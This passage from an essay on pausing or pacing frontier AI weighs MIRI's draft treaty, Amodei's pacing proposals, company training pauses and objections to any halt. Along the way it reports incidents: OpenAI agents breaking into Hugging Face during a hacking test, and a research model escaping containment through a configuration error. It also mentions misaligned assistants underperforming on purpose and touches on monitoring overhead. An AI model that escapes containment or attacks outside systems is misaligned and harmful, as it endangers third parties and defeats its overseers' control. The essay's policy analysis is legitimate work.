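The five-year figure holds only if algorithms don't improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, after three years sixteen chips would need only about two months to match what a five-year run achieves today. To keep the original safety margin, the council would have to cut the cluster limit from sixteen chips to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years, and less than one after three. Inspectors would then have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues don't know whether that is possible, and consider it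 morally undesirable in any case.

Progress can also come in sudden jumps that averages don't show. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation required by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of normal progress. A different approach to AI might need far less computation than present methods, and the chip rules would do little to control it.

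The draft therefore restricts research into better ways to train general-purpose systems, training spread across many small sites, more efficient AI chips, and better ways to manufacture those chips. An international office would sort this work into controlled research, which scientists could do under monitoring, and prohibited research, which members could not fund, teach, publish or host. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and medical diagnosis, would remain legal, and the draft encourages it.

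An obvious objection is that restricting research would freeze a great deal of useful science. Scher and colleagues propose the restrictions reluctantly, calling them "normally a bad idea", but argue that if only computation were limited, capabilities would keep growing through better algorithms. The arithmetic above makes this hard to dispute for any halt meant to last more than a few years. A six-month pause could work without such restrictions, and the 2023 letter did not ask for them.

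They also hope the damage outside AI will be negligible, but this is less convincing. The factories that make AI chips use some of the same processes to make phone chips, so a ban on advances in manufacturing "AI-relevant" chips could slow progress in ordinary electronics. Within AI, a method that lets a hospital train a diagnostic model on a tenth of the data might also help someone train a general-purpose system, and an official would have to decide whether to treat it as medical or general-purpose research.

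Safety research would face a milder version of the problem. Scientists could still study every model that exists when the treaty begins, including those far above the ceiling, which would give them plenty of material for several years. But they could not check whether their methods still work on more capable systems, and the authors expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in those systems.

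### Who governs, and for how long

An earlier version of the text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, proposed an international agency under a council of fifteen states, which would make most decisions by majority vote. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have held seats automatically, and the other ten members would have been elected. In the November 2025 text, the council starts with two members, the United States and China, and can act only when both agree. A technical body under a director-general runs the daily work, and either member can veto its decisions.

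The change makes the agreement easier for the two leading powers to accept, because no one can outvote them. Other countries would get less from it, since a French laboratory, for example, would need written permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector to train a model of modest size.

The paper argues that requiring unanimity protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them, because both powers would have to agree. But it underrates the fact that either power could also block tightening. Some progress in algorithms would probably continue despite the research ban, so the rules would have to be tightened regularly to stay equally strict. The director-general could tighten a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both powers consented.

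The agreement has no end date and, according to the proposal, might have to last for decades. Possible conditions for lifting the restrictions include a field of alignment research with several years of success, a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls against misuse. The proposal acknowledges that a halt of about five years might reduce the risk substantially. It calls for a treaty that permits a long halt because experts disagree widely on how hard alignment is, and leaders can end the halt early if alignment proves easy.

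Some researchers think a short pause would be enough because AI systems could do the alignment research themselves. Scher and colleagues reply that the first systems able to help might not be able to solve alignment quickly, and that more capable ones would be dangerous to build before anyone had solved it. Developers would also need good reason to trust the help, and a misaligned assistant might not do its best work.

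A member that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice and, within that time, either hand the council control of its covered clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or permanently disable them. The authors admit they found little precedent for exit terms this strict.

### The AI treaty that already exists

States have already negotiated a binding treaty on AI, though it has little to do with frontier training. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe (2026) calls it the first legally binding international treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

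Members must assess and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to those values, and must consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. The convention sets no limit on computation, so a company could train a model of any size in a member state without breaching it. Governments must follow the convention's rules in their own use of AI, but each decides how far to impose them on private companies, as Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* reported. Activities that protect national security are exempt, so a military laboratory would face even fewer constraints.

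Even these mild terms have been slow to gain legal force. Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in late October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, but not China. Only the European Union had ratified the convention, in May 2026, about twenty months after signing it. The EU declared that it would apply the convention to private companies through its existing AI Act. According to *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia article, the convention takes effect three months or more after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them Council of Europe member states. If the four remaining ratifications had come in the first week of December, it would have taken effect in April 2027.

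The delay is a bad sign for a treaty that would require far more of governments, but it isn't conclusive. They had little reason to hurry over a convention that changes so little for them, and they might move faster if they thought lives depended on it.

### The missing political will

Scher and colleagues admit that the will to adopt their agreement does not exist. They judged that, as of mid-2025, neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence to halt development. They kept this admission when the agreement appeared in the proceedings of an AI safety conference in July 2026.

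Their first reply is that political will can change quickly. MIRI observes that many policies lack it until they suddenly have it, and names an alarming near miss, a surge of public support and better understanding among policymakers as possible causes. That is true of the policies that succeeded, but many others never gained support, so the observation is little help in estimating the odds. It is a better argument for preparing a treaty in advance, because a suddenly alarmed government will have little time to define a covered cluster, and keeping a finished draft ready takes very little effort.

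The other reply is that states can start with smaller steps, each of which has some value even if the later ones never happen. Scher and colleagues sketch a path that begins with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders, including a promise not to be first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against power grids, hospitals, banks or elections. Both countries would start tracking their own chips and research. Next they would open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential systems and notify each other before large training runs. They would negotiate limits and test ways to verify them only after these steps, and the full agreement would come last.

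The paper presents this path as an illustration and does not recommend it. The annotations to the earlier draft were blunter, advising against smaller first steps because the situation was "already clearly out-of-hand". *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) similarly urged governments in September to act at once "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Waiting for a disaster to create the political will is risky, since the next one may be too large to recover from. But developers would still need to know, before training starts, which runs a prohibition on superintelligence makes illegal. Miotti's 2023 treaty used computation to determine this, as MIRI's draft does.

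Delay also weakens the draft's compute ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. If algorithms kept improving at the rate its authors cite, a training run of that size in December 2026 would produce about as capable a model as a run of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in August 2025. A ceiling as strict as the original would now be about 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

The focus on training has also become dated. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed the arrival of superintelligence merely by running. Nine months later, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's new code. A treaty negotiated now would probably have to restrict what existing models may work on, which Scher and colleagues expected to be harder to monitor than training. The register of chips would be useful under either kind of treaty, and it is the part governments could begin at home before anyone signs.

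## The case for slowing down without stopping

While treaty advocates looked for ways to stop frontier training, the heads of several leading AI companies came to support pacing in 2026, which means slowing the growth of AI's capabilities without halting training. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, compares this to flattening a curve, with development speeding up or slowing down depending on whether security and institutions can cope.

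A company that slows down without stopping keeps its products and most of its lead, and safety researchers get more time with each generation of models. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Rao (2026) extends the argument to people who want AI as soon as possible, holding that slow development goes smoothly and therefore ends up being fast.

### How Amodei changed his position

In January 2026, Dario Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that a general slowdown was untenable. If democracies stopped, he wrote, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he saw no way to convince them to stop. He did accept that democracies could deny those countries advanced chips and use the resulting lead to build AI more carefully.

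In June Anthropic said it expected to pause if its rivals verifiably did, and Marina Favaro and Jack Clark explained why the company would not pause first. One laboratory can pause immediately, but they thought this would do little except change which developer leads, and that everyone could be less safe if the least cautious developers caught up.

Amodei's own proposals that month dealt with dangerous models and did not try to slow development. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he complained that legislation moves far more slowly than AI. He wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

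By 12 September, Amodei had decided that developers also had to slow down. He gave two reasons in "We Must Pace the Frontier". First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was doing more of the work of building its successors. Second, the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked outside systems in July had shown what more capable misaligned agents might do.

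He still thought the 2023 pause letter had made little sense when it appeared. The models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can study, and he believed an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk. This is a fairly good answer to Dwarkesh Patel's question of what a pause would be for. But a stronger model will always be a better subject for research, so a developer could use the same reasoning to put off slowing down again.

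His plan had three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and has since begun working with such evaluators.

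Six days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued along similar lines in *An Alien Mind* (2026), which called for stronger safeguards and international coordination and included a section on pacing self-improvement. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed Amodei's essay within hours, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, disagreed. So did President Trump, who told reporters later that month that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

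Amodei changed his mind less than it might seem. In Part 2 of the essay, on 30 November, he still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He wrote that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build it safely. His view of China had hardly changed since January. He had mostly become willing to give up more of the American lead in order to proceed cautiously.

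### Five principles for a law

Part 2 outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and they would have to disclose serious incidents. Checks before a commercial release come too late if a model causes harm inside the laboratory or escapes from it.

Government agencies, or testers they license, would also examine the models. The government could block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public were unacceptable. Amodei wants these decisions to follow a defined administrative process so that they aren't arbitrary or secret. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project research group, supports giving the government this power but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgement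 calls while the science of risk assessment is so undeveloped.

The law would require embedded evaluators. Amodei compares this to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. An outside tester sees a finished model for a few weeks, whereas someone with an employee's access could notice that engineers had switched off a safeguard because it slowed them down.

The remaining two principles directly concern speed. One is a waiting period before a new model may help build the next one. The other, pacing itself, would set capability thresholds and block the training or deployment of any model that crosses one without a matching improvement in safety and security. If no company could show such an improvement, frontier training would stop. The difference between pacing and a conditional pause therefore depends on how strict the regulator is.

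OpenAI had moved towards a similar rule in September. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by attempting tasks and receiving scores. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in the nuclear and aviation industries. OpenAI calls a full safety case an aspiration for now.

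Lifland would rather cap the computation that companies use for AI research. An inspector can count chips and hours, but would have to trust somebody's opinion about whether a safety case is good enough. A cap is cruder, since it slows careful and careless developers equally, but a company would find it harder to argue its way past one.

Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he would not let a company escape liability for negligence by showing that it complied with that law. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026), otherwise one of Amodei's sharper critics, strongly agrees on both points.

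### How the waiting period would work

AI companies have used their models for years to filter training data and speed up the arithmetic on their chips. Recursive self-improvement with no human involvement is the other extreme. Amodei thinks it would be dangerous for any company to do this, and the waiting period is his attempt to set a limit before that point.

Suppose a company finishes training a model much more capable than its last one. For the next 60 to 90 days, it could not use the new model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. Its researchers would keep using the old model while evaluators examined the new one. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

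The research that a company loses depends on how much better the new model is. If it would make research go s times as fast as the old one does, a wait of w days costs

days lost = w × (1 − 1/s)

If a model speeds up research by 10%, a 60-day wait sets research back by about five days. The setback is 30 days if the model doubles the speed of research and 54 days if it multiplies it by ten. The rule is therefore mild while AI contributes little to research and becomes stricter as self-improvement accelerates, as a speed limit should. It also caps how many times a year one model can help build the next.

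Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, as an experiment. It applies to each new model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" but exempts work on safety and security.

| | Anthropic's own wait | Proposed legal wait |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 14 days | 60 to 90 days at first |
| Most cycles of self-improvement in a year | 26 | 4 to 6 |
| Research lost per cycle if each model doubles the speed | 7 days | 30 to 45 days |
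| Lifland's estimate of the delay to full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | About 2 months |
| Lifland's estimate of the delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Who can change it | Anthropic | Congress, or the agency |

Lifland's figures are medians from a forecasting model, with wide uncertainty. He also assumes that the wait covers every incremental improvement, which he admits is generous. Amodei's legal version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could release a series of small upgrades to its own researchers and argue that none was significant. Exempting safety work creates a similar problem. Teaching a model to follow instructions reliably makes it safer, but also makes it a better research assistant. Someone inside the company would have to watch how researchers use each new model, which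 is a good reason to have the embedded evaluators in place first.

Competition helps explain the gap between 14 and 60 days, because Anthropic's own wait slows only Anthropic, while a legally required wait would slow every American company at the frontier.

### What the companies held back

OpenAI stopped some of its training in August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August, gives two reasons. In July, during an internal test of hacking skills, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The company also had early evidence that Astra, a model it was about to release, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework.

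OpenAI ran no reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models meant for release, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. This was a sensible stage to interrupt because a model may run code and use networks during reinforcement learning, so a badly contained one can reach other people's computers. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, and the largest planned run was still on hold at the time of the announcement.

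OpenAI estimated that monitoring a model takes about 20% as much computation as running it, according to 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The monitoring system is supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. Altman said that the next release would still come soon but that later ones would suffer. The article also reports that some online commenters suspect a company could use safety to explain away a training run that was going badly, and notes that outsiders would find it hard to tell the difference.

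About a month later, the safeguards OpenAI had added after the Hugging Face attack proved insufficient, Kahn reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). A research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again as AI develops.

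Training restarted on 1 October after 11 days, in environments cut off from the internet, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). That would put the start of the pause around 20 September, but Condon dates the decision to 25 September, which would make the pause about six days long. Both Reuters and Radar Digital reported the restart on 24 October, more than three weeks after it happened. Even the length of this pause is hard to establish from outside. OpenAI lost up to 11 days of frontier training and had to rebuild the test environments.

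Amodei says no incident prompted Anthropic's delay. The company put off pretraining its next model from November until at least January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve alignment and protect the model's weights from theft. Parekh says dozens of technical staff had already moved from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others were following. Parekh also says Anthropic stopped the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the software that detects harmful requests. Holding back a release protects the public from misuse, but does little to slow self-improvement if the company's own researchers can still use the model.

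Amodei thinks six weeks is a lot, given how small the gaps between the leading American companies are. In Lifland's model, the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Both could be right, because a delay can set a company back in the race while barely changing when dangerous AI arrives. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the next run will start later but with better methods.

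These episodes show that a frontier company will sometimes interrupt training for safety. OpenAI did it twice, when its investors were already disappointed by its growth. But in August it decided for itself what to stop and when its safeguards were good enough, and its judgement proved wrong within weeks. Its two pauses add up to at most 25 days, compared with the six months that the 2023 letter asked of every laboratory. Both ended before Anthropic's delay began, so the two companies never held back at the same time.

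Amodei defends this arrangement as temporary. He answers critics of self-regulation by saying that voluntary measures are a first step towards a law. He also warned in Part 2, as Stanton reported, that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves.

### Whether a slower pace is enough

Lifland welcomes the waiting period but thinks the whole plan is too small. He expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States could slow down for long enough only if it had an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, try very hard to negotiate such an agreement, and resume only if the negotiations failed.

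Amodei and Lifland disagree most about how long alignment will take. If a year or two of extra work would greatly reduce the danger, American companies might be able to take much of that time without falling behind China, especially if export controls slow China down. If alignment takes a decade, slowing down at home would use up the American lead and leave the problem unsolved. Mowshowitz seems right to complain that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that good practice can make the risks very small. Amodei explains in some detail why today's models are useful to study, but this does not show that one or two years of study would be enough.

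The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström wants the companies to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that runaway self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude, so six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days.

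Slowing down without stopping makes sense only if developers can detect danger early enough to respond. Amodei thinks they can, because testing will reveal it in time. But OpenAI twice discovered that its containment was inadequate when a model got out. Both failures did little harm because the models were not capable enough to do more, so they are weak evidence that the next warning will also come in time.

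Anthropic's other reply is that rivals would continue if it stopped alone. This is a reasonable defence of one company but a weaker one of the whole group. When the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all say they want to go slower, much of the competition each fears comes from the others. Competition law is a real obstacle to a joint stop, as Amodei's second step acknowledges, and China is another. Neither prevents the four from jointly asking Congress for a legal pause, and Amodei has made clear that he does not want one.

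### The race to the top and the charge of self-interest

Amodei justifies building frontier AI with what he calls a race to the top, in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, recruits choose Anthropic because of it, and rivals copy the practice to compete for staff. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, and says this almost always has an effect. He concedes that the method works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

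Mowshowitz accepts that the recruiting effect is real, but considers Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate". Rivals who copy it would all be racing towards superintelligence with inadequate safeguards. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can still influence others, which weakens the case for pushing to stay first.

Another weakness of the position is its vagueness. Leicht, who expects governments to try pacing before long, wrote in November that nobody knew what it would mean in practice. As a result, opponents attack proposals that supporters never made, and supporters promise benefits that no actual rule would deliver. Part 2, published twelve days later, partly answers him, because a wait of 60 to 90 days is a definite rule that people can model and criticise. But the thresholds for pacing proper, which would determine whether the law slows anyone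 down, remain undefined.

Some critics think the companies' warnings are good for business. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* pointed out that Anthropic's June call for the option of a pause came days after it confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, and not long after a funding round that valued it at close to $1 trillion. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, said the big AI companies were jumping on a "hype train". Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted the same timing. Anthropic's shares were also up about 8% in early trading after it announced the November delay.

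The timing makes a commercial motive plausible, since warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power. But some of what Amodei proposes is hard to explain by self-interest. His law would apply to Anthropic itself, let states impose stricter rules, leave the company open to lawsuits and put outsiders in its offices. Whatever the company's motives in June, OpenAI's agents did break into Hugging Face in July. Self-interest is a bigger problem for the voluntary measures. Investors rewarded Anthropic for a six-week delay, but nobody knows what the company would do if the next delay lasted a year and the share price fell.

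## The case against any halt

Amodei opposes a halt but would let a regulator stop individual models. Others object more strongly, for conflicting reasons. Some expect superintelligence soon and think it could prevent deaths that will occur each year it is delayed, while others think it is too remote to worry about. Several of their arguments weigh heavily against a treaty lasting decades but barely apply to a six-month pause.

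The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, supports restraint in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), which he wrote in a personal capacity. He takes most of the objections seriously, but argues that anyone who admits humanity might survive only by slowing down, and still opposes slowing down, is in effect planning for humanity to die in that case. An opponent can answer that restraint might also cause disasters that would not otherwise happen. Carlsmith accepts this, so the disagreement is about which disasters are more likely.

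### Delay costs lives and wealth

Around 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing, postponing it would mean losing many of those lives, along with the wealth it would create. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

His simplest model gives people alive today an average of 40 more years. A successful launch would cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it still raises life expectancy when

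(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97%

This compares launching now with never launching, and few supporters of a halt want superintelligence never to exist. Bostrom therefore adds time to the model. Safety research cuts the risk by a fixed fraction each year, while people continue to die at a rate m₀ of 1/40 a year. After a successful launch the death rate is m₁, or 1/1,400. Another year's wait is worthwhile as long as it removes more risk than it costs in deaths, and that stops being true when the risk has fallen to

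P = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

where r is the continuous rate at which the risk falls. The table combines this threshold with the waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 5% | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
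| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits occur when the starting risk is high and research reduces it slowly. When research barely reduces the risk, launching is optimal in the model even at a 69% chance of killing everyone, because the deaths during another year of waiting would outweigh the reduction in risk. Most people would refuse to launch at those odds, which suggests that the model omits something they care about.

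In Bostrom's model, a 50% starting risk that falls by 10% a year gives a wait of 9.4 years before launch. The wait rises to 11.3 years if people discount the future at 3% a year, then drops to 6.7 years if life after a successful launch would also be twice as good, which is roughly how the model represents greater wealth.

The expected gain in lifespan matters more. If a successful launch added only 20 years to the average life, Bostrom's formula would give a wait of about 20 years in the same case. With a starting risk of 20%, the wait would rise from 8 months to about 11 years. The argument for haste therefore depends on superintelligence both being safe and making lives extraordinarily long.

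The death rate also looks too high for short delays. A rate of 1/40 a year means 200 million deaths a year in a population of 8 billion, over three times the number implied by Bostrom's own daily figure. Carlsmith uses 0.75% a year, which matches actual deaths. With that rate, the formula gives a wait of about 20 years instead of 9.4. The true answer is somewhere between, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, but for a delay of only a few years, Carlsmith's rate is much closer to the actual one.

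The model in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* also counts only people who already exist. Commenters on the online forum LessWrong objected that these people care about their children and about humanity's survival, not just about living longer. Bostrom replied that he was working out what one moral view implies, and that he would not endorse that view all things considered.

Carlsmith gives future generations substantial weight and puts the risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1% a year. On his figures, another year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future people get. He thinks safety research could easily achieve that reduction each year for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

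Specialised AI systems could also save some lives without superintelligence, which would reduce the harm of waiting. In *Stop!* (2026), Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, calls for a halt but would keep developing systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Bostrom doubts that such systems would lower death rates quickly, since new treatments need long trials and then have to reach billions of people.

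In the worst case, a six-month pause would lead to about 30 million deaths, if it delayed AI's cures by a full six months and they would have prevented every death. To be worthwhile for the people alive today, the pause would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.4 percentage points. A 20-year treaty would have to lower it by at least 15 points, which is possible only if the risk starts at least that high. This makes the objection much more serious for a long treaty. *AI pause can be the best course of action* defends a pause even at a starting risk of 5%, despite five years of preventable deaths. But at Carlsmith's death rate, nearly 4% of the people alive today would die in those five years, so the pause would have to remove most of the risk to be worthwhile for them.

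Bostrom advises developing AI quickly until a system is capable of superintelligence, then pausing for months or a few years. He expects safety research to progress fastest in the weeks and months after developers have such a system but before they release it widely, because researchers can then test the system itself. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, treats Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent. Bostrom would indeed speed up the early stages in many of his scenarios. His plan also depends on developers recognising when to pause and being able to do so, which competition would make difficult.

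### The overhang

If companies stop training but keep buying chips and improving their algorithms, unused capacity builds up. The first training run after the pause could then be much larger than the last one before it. Bostrom warns that this overhang could make progress more explosive than if AI had advanced steadily, and that society would have missed the chance to adapt to the models in between.

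Epoch AI, a research group, has estimated that the computation used in frontier training grows four- to fivefold a year. At fourfold growth, the computation used in training could jump by a factor of √4, or 2, after a six-month pause. If algorithms also improve at the threefold yearly rate that MIRI cites, effective computation could jump by a factor of about 3.5. The calculation is extended in the next table.

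| Length of halt | Chips and research continue | Chips stop, research continues | Both stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.5-fold | 1.7-fold | None |
| 2 years | 144-fold | 9-fold | None |
| 5 years | About 250,000-fold | 243-fold | None |

The larger figures are upper limits, because companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't train with them, and Carlsmith expects research to slow without large experiments. The table shows why the objection matters little for a six-month pause. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train and GPT-4 more than 10²⁵, so a normal step between generations was already more than thirtyfold. A jump after a pause would also only return developers to roughly where they would have been without it, with six more months to prepare.

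A longer halt requires controlling chips. Krueger (2026) argues in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* that people can stop AI but need to target the chips. MIRI's draft treaty does this by letting its council limit chip production. Sanders's data centre bill would help, but chips could still pile up in warehouses or in other countries.

Chip limits do not stop algorithms from improving, though, so the middle column keeps growing, and MIRI would restrict research too. The limits also let companies keep the chips that now run models for customers, and a company could switch many of them to training on the day a halt ended. In Bostrom's extreme case, a pause lasts until dangerous models can run on consumer hardware, and enforcement becomes impossible.

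Regulators could also lift a limit in stages, with a safety review at each step, instead of allowing one large jump. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* goes further and rejects a pause in favour of adjustable limits on the computation available for AI research and a tax on deploying models above certain capability levels. It argues that a pause does not maximise the time spent in the most important stages of development. But staged limits require a regulator that can judge where those stages begin, whereas a complete stop is simpler to define.

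### A pause that never ends

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, fears that AI would not recover from a pause. The essay attributes progress to two forces, rising investment and Moore's law, the long-run improvement in computer chips. Investment depends on momentum and the mood of the markets, so a pause "probably equals an AI winter", a period when money and interest dry up. Only the slow improvement in chips would remain. For wolajacy, never building superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate existential risk.

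Investors do not seem to fear every delay. Anthropic's shares rose when it announced a training delay. A pause with a fixed end date is also easier to finance than one that lasts until a legislature or an international council is satisfied. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, defends a version in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) in which a company moves its staff to alignment and product work, and resumes training if others do not follow its example. Customers would keep paying during the pause.

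The field has also recovered from earlier AI winters, one in the 1970s and another that began in the late 1980s. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk of a stop lasting extremely long, because people will not forget something so valuable. She compares the fear of a very long stop to that of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they never get warm again.

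For someone who is 60, a 30-year interruption might as well be permanent, even though Grace is probably right that demand for AI would survive. Some bans have also outlasted the original worry. Many countries have prohibited human reproductive cloning for decades, and few people are campaigning to lift the bans. AI has far more paying customers than cloning ever had, so the pressure to resume would be much stronger.

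Bostrom describes how a halt could continue indefinitely. Whenever the launch date arrives, the people in charge may prefer to wait longer, and their successors may do the same. Competition would normally prevent this, but an international body that controlled every developer would have no competitors. MIRI's draft treaty increases the risk because either the United States or China could block any relaxation, and leaving would be difficult. The possibility of a permanent halt is therefore a serious objection to that treaty but a weak one to a pause with a fixed term.

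The claims that a pause would destroy investment and that it would create an overhang weaken each other. If investment collapses, companies will not buy the chips that would cause a sudden jump in capability when the pause ends. If they keep buying chips, investors must still expect AI development to resume. Frontier research could continue even if chip purchases collapsed, but probably with far fewer people and experiments.

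### The power to stop AI everywhere

At a DealBook panel in November, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause on frontier training. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied that a ban on AI training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). Bostrom also warns that the apparatus needed to enforce a pause could push the world towards totalitarianism.

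How much surveillance a halt needs depends on what it restricts. Inspectors can look for large data centres without reading anyone's private messages. But a government would have to watch researchers and ordinary computers to be confident that nobody is secretly improving algorithms. Carlsmith finds even the first kind of monitoring somewhat frightening, and the second much more so.

He worries less about national regulators, because a body that can stop a technology does not need to possess it. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and several manufacturers can still compete. An AI regulator could work the same way, examining each company's safety case while keeping that company's methods secret from its competitors.

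That separation is much harder to maintain between rival states. Before approving an American model, an international body might need to study the most sensitive details of its design. The United States would assume that Chinese staff would pass them on, and China would fear the same about its own models. The two countries could share everything, but then the leader would lose its advantage and AI development could merge into one enormous project. Alternatively, one country could become strong enough to impose the rules on everyone else. Carlsmith's main worries about restraint include the concentration of power in either arrangement and the danger that democracies would lose ground to authoritarian states.

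Bostrom notes that if a government stops commercial developers but exempts its own security agencies, AI work would move towards the military, where outsiders can see less and the temptation to use AI for a coup or for war is greater.

But an AI race without a treaty can also concentrate power, because a company or government that reaches superintelligence well ahead of the rest may be able to dominate them. A halt gives legislatures and courts time to prepare checks against this. Carlsmith suggests limiting the enforcers' powers too, with several independent oversight bodies, transparency requirements and expiry dates. These safeguards would help, but expiry dates are hard to reconcile with a treaty meant to last until alignment is solved.

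A voluntary six-month pause creates almost none of these powers. The objection gets stronger as the halt gets longer, because a longer halt needs tighter control over research. It is probably the best argument against MIRI's full draft, but a much weaker one against a register of large chip clusters.

### Those who doubt the danger

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, rejected the premise of the 2023 letter. That April, he and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, discussed in a livestream why they thought a six-month pause was a bad idea. LeCun argued that systems like GPT-4 were still far from human-level intelligence and that governments should regulate products and leave research alone. Ng expected AI to bring great benefits in education, health care and other areas, which a pause would delay. He thought that only governments could enforce a pause, and that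 having them halt a technology they did not understand would set a terrible precedent.

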